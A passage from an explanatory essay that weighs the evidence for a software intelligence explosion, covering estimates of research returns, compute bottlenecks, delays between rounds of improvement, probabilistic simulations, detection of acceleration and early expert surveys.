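| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision and reinforcement learning, papers | From 1.2 | 0.73–2.09 in one field, 0.38–2.71 in the other |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and computing power | About 0.96 | – |
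| Cunningham and colleagues | AI software, companies' staff and computing power | 1 | – |

The 0.96 estimate for r comes from comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing power takes about two-thirds of the research budget, so it gets two-thirds of the weight, and total effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, slightly slower than effort, so r is slightly below 1.

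Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also reviewed the evidence on software in a 2025 report. Cunningham and colleagues cite that report and the study by Erdil's group as finding that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of researchers. In other words, β is above zero, and an explosion would need the extra research effort that AI supplies.

The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and their intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. For example, a language researcher might use an idea from computer vision, but the vision papers aren't counted as effort on language. Ho and Whitfill suspect that leaving out academic research makes their estimates too low. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. If software improves threefold a year, lowering the annual growth of effort from 2.5-fold to twofold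 raises r from 1.2 to 1.6.

The numbers for software progress are even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how much algorithms improve each year. If research effort triples each year, each estimate gives a different r:

| Improvement in algorithms per year | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of frontier models | 0.83 |
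| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Small models have improved more slowly because some ideas only help much when there is a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Companies have been increasing their computing power and improving their software at the same time, so researchers may be crediting software with gains that required more computing power. In that case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing, which is the situation a software intelligence explosion assumes.

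But the difference between large and small models might partly reflect researchers' goals. They expected more computing power every year and looked for methods that would use it well. If computing power were fixed, they or their AI successors might look for methods that work well in small runs.

Other omissions probably make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training on particular skills or better tools. They also count effective researchers, although one genius may achieve what no number of mediocre researchers could. Chan and colleagues discuss errors in both directions and don't claim to know which are larger, which seems right. The data make it hard to rule out an r above 1, but someone with good independent reasons to expect a lower value would not find them persuasive.

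### Do Thorstad's objections keep r below 1?

The β in the equation already accounts for Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find. The argument shows that β is above zero, but an explosion is impossible only if β is at least as large as λ.

His own example of computer chips shows that r can be far above 1 even when research productivity falls dramatically. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. So r was about 5. Chips didn't cause an explosion because people did most of the research, and better chips didn't proportionally increase the number of people. This r counts spending on equipment as well as labour, so the figure for extra researchers alone would be lower.

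The behaviour of current AI agents is better evidence for his view. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. If every AI system runs out of ideas this quickly, adding more copies won't help much. But the experiment held the agents' ability fixed, and in an explosion each generation working on the problem would be more capable than the last.

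Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He also contrasts exponential growth in computing power with linear gains in Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength.

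Whether AI progress looks explosive depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds therefore improve exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

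The growth equation avoids the problem by measuring efficiency instead. If software needs half as much computing power, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, regardless of one's view of intelligence. This is a good reply to the claim that feedback can't accelerate, but it gives up part of what Good and Chalmers argued for. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because it adds AI workers without making any of them cleverer. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Anyone who expects machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice must therefore also argue that a huge workforce would discover how to build them.

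Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If AI can improve only some parts of a system, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can work on the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the maximum speed, its speed can at most double.

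Defenders of an explosion accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but they disagree with Thorstad about how much software could improve first. Chan and colleagues' example requires a 512-fold improvement, which is less than algorithms have improved since GPT-2. Nobody knows whether another improvement of that size is possible on the same hardware. A model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek shows that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome bottlenecks from tasks that are hard to automate, but it includes improvements to hardware as well as software. Chan and colleagues admit there are no data on which tasks would stay hard to automate.

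### Millions of researchers and the same computers

The most serious bottleneck may be computing power, since AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows enormously while the computing power available for experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues' seventeen-month example leaves out this constraint.

Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction to r by assuming that a 1% increase in computing power raises research effort by about 0.67%, matching its share of research spending, and that a 1% increase in labour raises it by the other 0.33%. Extra AI researchers then add only a third as much to research effort as the basic equation assumes, so r must be divided by three. The 1.9 for language models becomes 0.63, the 1.2 becomes 0.4, and all the central estimates fall below 1. The corrected r exceeds 1 only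 if the original exceeds 3, which is near the top of the interval for language models.

Labour and computing power might be even harder to substitute than this. Economists often combine two inputs with the following formula, where K is computing power, L is labour and both start at 1:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is zero, the formula becomes the kind that Ho and Whitfill use, in which extra labour always helps. If ρ is negative, research effort can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ), which it approaches as L grows and L^ρ shrinks towards zero. With ρ at −0.2, that limit is 2⁵, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the same value and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

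A thirtyfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into four months, at least until ideas became harder to find. So a bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration could still allow a very abrupt change. The maximum speed-up depends heavily on ρ. It is 4 times if ρ is −0.5 and 1,024 times if ρ is −0.1, and no one has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two at leading AI companies. If one were hard to replace with the other, companies would keep them in similar proportions even when one became much cheaper.

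The answer depends on how the model measures computing power. In the specification that counts all the computing power available for research, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a software intelligence explosion is possible if r is high enough. In the specification that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, they are poor substitutes, and an explosion is impossible whatever the value of r.

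More efficient software doesn't remove the problem in the second version. Suppose a company has enough computing power for twenty experiments at the scale of its best model. If its researchers make training twice as efficient, each experiment needs half as much computing power, but the company will use the same improvement to build a better model. Experiments at the new model's scale will need as much computing power as the old ones did, so the company can still run only twenty, and a million AI researchers would have to share the results.

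The dispute is largely about whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test, which supports the pessimistic view. But researchers can already use very small training runs to predict some results of much larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve those predictions. AI systems doing research might also waste fewer experiments than people do, or look for improvements that need no experiments.

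OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal. But the balance may be changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company that expected experiments to be the only bottleneck would have little reason to move computing power from experiments to AI labour.

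Ho and Whitfill propose testing the question directly by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each discovers. They also suggest checking how often a method that wins in small training runs still wins in large ones, though only companies with frontier-scale computers could run the most informative version of that test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

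Data could be another bottleneck. If software has improved mostly because companies bought or collected better training data, more AI researchers wouldn't automatically produce more of that data. In coding and mathematics, models can attempt problems and learn from the attempts that work. AI research is partly like this, since an agent can change code and see whether training gets faster. Medicine and many other subjects depend on slower feedback from the physical world, so AI might improve rapidly at AI research long before it does in those subjects.

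### The time between rounds of improvement

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it changes what an explosion would look like.

Suppose an AI system starts at level 2 and improves at a quarterly rate equal to the square of its level. If it improves continuously, the equation reaches infinity in about six weeks. If it can only apply its improvements at the end of each quarter, its level rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and is about 3.3 million at the end of the year. With these separate rounds of improvement, the level remains finite after any finite number of rounds, however large each improvement is.

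Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and the improvements add up without limit. Rounds that halve in length each time, like the doublings of Chalmers's self-accelerating AIs, shorten quickly enough. Rounds that take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on do not, because their total time has no limit. Growth can therefore stay faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. Li and colleagues found the same for a fixed delay.

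Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes could shrink towards zero. Some kinds of feedback are quick, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions in seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades.

This is a problem for the later stages of Chan and colleagues' example, in which the ninth doubling takes two weeks. The longest training runs currently take three months or more. If every improvement required one, a single run would have to deliver about six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, to keep up that pace. Companies could avoid some of the delay by updating an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten their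 own training, though they didn't suggest this could continue forever.

If an explosion happens, Ord expects it to go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential, at the speed of human research. It would speed up as AI took over and the rounds got shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds were as short as possible. Finally, it would level off near a limit, which could be set by physics, the available data or the type of AI system and might be far below the greatest possible intelligence.

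His analysis also weakens the link between r and the final outcome. An estimate of r describes how software responds to research only over the range where it was measured, but whether growth eventually reaches infinity depends on the whole future of the process. Ord therefore treats a measurement above or below the threshold as limited evidence for or against an explosion. He also warns that the danger doesn't depend on growth reaching infinity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

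### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

All these models describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already useful enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing.

To measure AI's ability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' scores on many tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

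r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software) > 1

They set r at 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. For the last quantity they use 6.5, from the historical relationship between computing power and ECI scores, so doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points. The remaining quantity therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so acceleration sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

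To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, below the threshold. At 15% per point, research would have become more than nine times as productive over the same period.

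Even the 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive if experiments are still slow. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's later assessment that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress is proportional to research effort, a factor of 1.7 spread over 16 points is only about 3% per point.

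However, an average over the whole period can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An AI system that can't quite do a task alone may save little time, but a slight improvement can let it take over the whole task. The latest points could therefore be worth more than 9% even if the earlier ones were worth much less.

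The threshold also depends on r, which the other estimates leave very uncertain.

| r | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38% |
| 0.83 | 19% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.2 | 13% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

If r is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the rough 9% would already be enough to make the feedback self-sustaining. With an r of 0.4, the feedback would fall far short even if AI became much more useful. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, and even weaker evidence about how far away the threshold is.

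Some abilities could improve much faster than others even after AI research passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve rapidly at speeding up code and other tasks where success is easy to check, but slowly at work that requires judgement. Rapid progress in the narrow abilities could still spread to the broad ones if it led to a discovery such as a much more efficient way to learn.

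Better AI also strengthens the feedback by bringing in revenue and investment, which pay for more computers and data that improve AI further. This can accelerate progress even when software improvements alone can't, but only as fast as companies can raise money and build data centres. Outsiders can't yet calculate the combined effect, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

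## Turning uncertain parameters into a probability of explosion

Once AI does the research, software progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. To get a probability of explosion, a forecaster has to decide how likely each value of r is, and do the same for every other uncertain quantity in the model.

### From an interval to a probability

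Ho and Whitfill's estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* come with 90% intervals. For computer vision, the interval for r runs from 0.73 to 2.09. One way to turn this into a probability is to assume that r has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a ratio, because r is then as likely to be more than double the central value as less than half of it. A 90% interval covers 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the middle, so:

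median of r = √(0.73 × 2.09) ≈ 1.24

standard deviation of ln r = ln(2.09 ÷ 0.73) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.32

The threshold is ln 1, which is zero, and the middle of the bell curve is ln 1.24, which is about 0.21. This puts the threshold 0.66 standard deviations below the middle, so about 75% of the probability lies above it.

The table repeats the calculation for the other fields. Ho and Whitfill don't publish these probabilities, which depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. For computer chess, the study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho gives only a standard error of 0.15, so that row uses a normal distribution centered on 0.83.

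| Field | 90% interval for r | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance that r is above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.07–3.21 | 97% | 7% |
| Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 | 75% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38–2.71 | 51% | 3% |
| Computer chess | 0.58–1.08 | 13% | about 0 |

The last column applies Ho and Whitfill's correction for scarce computing power, which raises the threshold for r from 1 to 3 and lowers the probability for language models from 97% to 7%. Someone who gives the correction a 50% chance of being right should put the probability at about 52%. Nearly all of their uncertainty is then about whether the correction is right, which the interval for r doesn't include.

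Even without that correction, 97% is too high, because it relies on paper counts to measure research effort. An equally wide distribution centred on 0.96, the estimate based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, gives only a 45% chance that r is above 1.

Reading the interval as a probability distribution also assumes that the forecaster had no opinion about r beforehand. Suppose a sceptic starts with a lognormal distribution for r, with a median of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in ln r, which gives a 12% chance that r is above 1. Updating on the computer-vision estimate by Bayes' rule raises this to only 34%, well short of 75%, because the estimate is too imprecise to outweigh such a firm prior.

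### How many years of progress in one

Acceleration could still be slow or stop early, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, asked how much AI progress would happen in a year once AI had taken over AI research. They measure it in years of recent AI progress, which came from both better software and more computing power. Their scenario holds hardware fixed, so all the progress has to come from better software.

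Their Monte Carlo simulation has three main inputs: how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the work, the value of r at that point, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. For r, they use a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. r falls as software approaches its limits, so progress eventually slows in every run. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

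These probabilities are conditional on AI having automated AI research. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that happening by 2035 can infer only a 30% chance that it both happens by then and leads to the three-year compression.

A rough calculation shows why the two probabilities differ so much. Suppose that computing power for training has recently grown 4.5-fold a year and software has become 2.7 times as efficient each year, so that effective computing power grows about 12-fold a year. Three years of progress is then a factor of about 1,800, and ten years is about 70 billion. At its ordinary pace, software progress alone would take about seven and a half years to produce a factor of 1,800. If automation made it eight times as fast, it would take about eleven months, even if r were exactly 1 and progress didn't accelerate any further. A large enough initial speed-up could therefore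 compress three years of progress into one without an intelligence explosion.

The ten-year compression is much more demanding because it requires room for a 70-billion-fold improvement in software. This makes the third input important, but it has the weakest support. In the comments on the paper, its author says he interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then asked others to review the results. He calls the estimates "especially speculative", and when a commenter objected that the range was too narrow, he agreed that the objection was fair. Raising the top of the range would make very dramatic explosions more probable, but if the bottom is too high, the simulation also has too few runs in which progress soon stalls.

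### Two conditions in place of one

A model with a single r treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

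Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, models research as a set of tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because in the model one outstanding result is equivalent to several adequate ones. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI fixed.

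Efficiency can't cause an explosion without capability, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. In the model, even an unlimited supply of AI labour can't raise research output above:

human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour multiplies output by at most 6 if AI can do half the tasks, and by at most about 370 if it can do nine-tenths. If σ is zero, so that tasks can't replace one another at all, the second limit drops to 10, as in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck.

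Capability can't cause an explosion without efficiency either. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computers to do the work of another 1,000. However many tasks its AI learns to automate, the same computers have to do them all, so total output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers. The AI workforce can grow only if efficiency keeps improving.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1:

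efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizon ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli can't observe the share of research tasks that AI can do, so he infers its growth from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The parameter k describes how research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. When k is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Some of the growth in horizons came from larger computers, so he uses s to count only the share that came from software.

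Each growth rate below is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a rate of 0.92 means multiplying by e^0.92, or about 2.5, every year.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research effort, measured by staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold) | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of the 50% time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold) | 1.57–2.36 |
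| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Spread of research work across task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

With the central values, the efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, and the capability returns are about 3.5. Both conditions hold, but lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would bring them down to the threshold.

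Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times and checked both conditions in each draw.

| Efficiency returns | Capability returns | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above 1 | 49% |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | 37% |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | 7% |
| Below 1 | Below 1 | 7% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of draws. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli considers this finding more robust than the 49% figure because it depends on how the two returns compare, not on whether either exceeds 1.

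He also calculated which input matters most, measuring uncertainty by the variance of the outcomes across draws, with an explosion counted as 1 and no explosion as 0. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of that variance on average. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produce an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Learning the other five inputs instead would remove 24%. Removing the remaining 31% requires knowing efficiency growth and the other inputs together, because a moderate rate of efficiency growth is enough for an explosion with some values of the other inputs and too slow with others.

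### What the 49% depends on

This is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he writes that it is "not the probability" of an explosion. Much of that evidence is noisy and describes a period when people did nearly all AI research. A simulation will give a result near 50% whenever its central estimate is close to the threshold and its inputs vary widely, so the figure mainly shows that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

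The choice of sources for efficiency growth has a large effect. Tadepalli combines four estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Growth rate | Weight | Draws with efficiency returns above 1 if this estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running AI models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 74% |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 66% |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 56% |
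| Improvements in language models that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | about 0 |

The last column is a rough recalculation using each source's own margin of error. The estimate of 0.09 has no published margin, so the recalculation uses the margin for training language models, as Tadepalli does.

He averages the four rates to get 0.92 and averages their margins of error to get the spread around it. The spread therefore reflects the uncertainty within each estimate but leaves out how much the sources disagree. One of the four estimates, 0.09, is almost six standard deviations below the middle of the resulting distribution, so the simulation almost never draws a value that low. Picking one source at random for each draw, with the same weights, would include the disagreement. The share of draws that pass the efficiency condition would hardly change (about 57% instead of 56%), but it would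 be obvious that this figure is an average of shares that range from 0 to 74% depending on the source.

The lowest estimate is hard to dismiss as an outlier. It comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more at larger scale. AI researchers couldn't count on growing scale if hardware were fixed. But the estimate based on the cost of running an AI model is closest to what Tadepalli's model requires, so he gives it half the weight. That estimate covers only a small set of openly available models over a short period.

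How research effort is measured matters almost as much. If effort grows at 0.64, the bottom of the range, about 82% of draws pass the efficiency condition. At 1.15, the top of the range, which allows for growth in computing power for experiments, about 29% do. Tadepalli bases his central value on leading AI companies, whose staff more than doubled each year. He notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. That figure would raise the central estimate of efficiency returns above 4, but it falls outside the range he simulated.

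Ranges can also shift a result when they extend further on one side of the central value than the other. The capability returns are 3.45 at the central values, but their median across the draws is 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend mostly downwards. The estimate of k rests on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours.

Drawing the inputs independently matters less here than in the ten-step argument about AGI. The efficiency condition is met in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. If those shares stay the same, both conditions are met in between 41% and 56% of draws, however they are correlated. The true figure would probably be towards the top of that range, because estimates of algorithmic progress feed into both efficiency growth and s. If algorithms have improved more slowly than researchers think, both conditions are harder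 to meet.

The model's omissions could change the result more than any of this. It leaves out computing power for experiments, and including that would probably lower the share of draws with an explosion. It also leaves out much of the benefit of AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research, and including that could raise the share. And it doesn't cover a world where AI has automated every research task.

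The 49% also can't be compared with Davidson and Houlden's 60%. Tadepalli counts a draw as an explosion if growth would keep accelerating forever, however slowly it starts. Davidson and Houlden measure progress in the year after a sudden speed-up, with limits on how far software can go. A draw with returns of 1.01 would be an explosion for Tadepalli but might produce very little extra progress in that first year.

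### Adding chance to the date

In the simulations so far, only the inputs are random, and they determine the rest of each run. But research also involves luck, since nobody knows when the next good idea will come. Li and colleagues keep the growth equation but make improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one depends on the software's current quality.

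They use Chan and colleagues' example, in which λ exceeds β by 0.39, and call this difference ε. If every improvement doubles software quality, the doubling times in that example become average waits for the next improvement, which start at 4.5 months and add up to 19 months.

In the idealised model, where r never changes, luck can affect when the explosion happens but not whether it does. If r is above 1, the average waits have a finite total, so the software reaches infinite quality at a finite date with probability 1. If r is 1 or lower, the waits don't get shorter on average, so infinitely many of them take infinitely long. If r eventually falls below 1 because software approaches a limit, its quality stays finite.

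Luck does affect the date, and by how much depends on the size of each improvement.

| Each improvement makes software | Average time to infinity | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | practically 0 |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

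Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many small improvements, but with only a few large ones, a single long wait can delay everything. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, and Li and colleagues treat the size of an improvement as a free choice. They present the dates as illustrations rather than forecasts.

The forecast's relative uncertainty also stays the same as the explosion approaches. If each improvement doubles software quality, the average time remaining is always 4.2 times the current average wait for an improvement, with a 5th percentile of 2.1 times and a 95th of 7.1 times. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time therefore has to begin while the average wait is at least 5.6 months. The example starts with a wait of 4.5 months, so the government would have to begin before then.

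### An infinite expected wait

When r is close to 1, a little uncertainty about r makes the time to infinity very uncertain, because that time is inversely proportional to r − 1. With the continuous version of the equation, it is about 17 months if r is 1.386, as in Chan and colleagues' example, 54 years if r is 1.01, and about 540 years if r is 1.001.

Values of r this close to 1 are improbable, but they greatly affect the average wait. An r within 0.001 of the threshold is about a tenth as likely as one within 0.01, but the wait is about ten times as long. Each tenfold reduction in the distance to 1 therefore adds about as much to the expected wait as the previous one did, and there are infinitely many such reductions. Li and colleagues prove that the expected wait is infinite for anyone whose distribution for r has positive density at the threshold, even if they are certain that r is above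 1 and that the explosion will therefore happen.

They illustrate this with a lognormal distribution based on the same computer-vision interval as above, which gives r a 74% chance of being above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to reach infinity is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of it taking more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The overall chance of reaching infinity within 17.3 months is therefore about 37%, half of 74%.

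The infinite average is therefore almost no guide to whether the explosion would be soon. A forecaster using this kind of model should report the median and some percentiles, since the average depends entirely on extremely long waits. Those waits also mean little in practice, because nobody expects computing power, the number of researchers and the value of r to stay fixed for centuries.

### What a delay changes

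If AI systems can put each improvement to work only after a fixed delay, growth in Li and colleagues' equation never reaches infinity. If the delay is three months, only AI systems that already exist can do research in the next three months. Their quality is finite, so they can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of every three-month period after that.

Even so, with a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that is 100 times as good as at the start would become 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed, so the result doesn't apply if AI systems can use some improvements immediately, for example by rewriting their own instructions.

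### How soon anyone could tell

If an explosion had begun, observers would first see improvements arriving slightly faster than before, which could also happen by luck. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements someone would have to observe to tell steady progress from accelerating progress, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. For small improvements, the answer is approximately:

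n ≈ (12 × z²)^(1/3) ÷ ℓ^(2/3)

For a 5% error rate, z is 1.645. The quantity ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of later ones, and equals ε × ln(1 + h), where h is the size of an improvement. If each improvement makes software 10% better and ε is 0.39:

ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.0372

n ≈ 3.19 ÷ 0.111 ≈ 29

The exact calculation gives 30, and the number is this small because evidence builds up quickly. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by about k × ℓ, and the next wait adds evidence roughly proportional to the square of that rise. The total over n improvements is proportional to n³ × ℓ², so dividing ℓ by eight only multiplies the number of observations needed by four.

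| Each improvement makes software | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If improvements are small enough, the observer can recognise the explosion while most of the time is still left. With 10% improvements, the observer can recognise it only after about two-thirds of the time has passed, when software is improving about three times as fast as at the start. If each improvement doubles software quality, the test gives an answer only after progress has become more than ten times as fast, a speed-up people would probably notice without a statistical test.

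These figures assume an ideal observer, who knows how fast improvements arrived before the acceleration and exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it were happening. The observer sees every improvement and the date it arrived, and knows that any acceleration must have begun with the first one. They decide only once, after a number of observations fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every improvement has many chances to raise a false alarm, so they need a stricter test. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that an observer who doesn't know the original rate needs about 1.6 times as many observations, or around 46 in this example. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough.

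Real observers don't even have an agreed list of improvements. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 6 October 2026, and three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. Counting advances in AI research would be harder, since outsiders see new models and published papers long after the ideas behind them, and may never see the ideas a company keeps secret. People inside a company have other evidence, such as how much each experiment improved its models. The formula covers only what an observer can learn from the timing of improvements, so it doesn't limit how much earlier insiders could notice an acceleration.

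## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

Every simulation in the previous section used ranges that somebody had to judge. Researchers can also ask people for the probability directly. Some have asked AI experts, others have asked people with good forecasting records, and a few economists have tried to infer it from bond prices. The estimates depend heavily on who answers, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the answers.

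### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years once such AI existed.

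| Group | Responses | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Far beyond humans within 30 years of that (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
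| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

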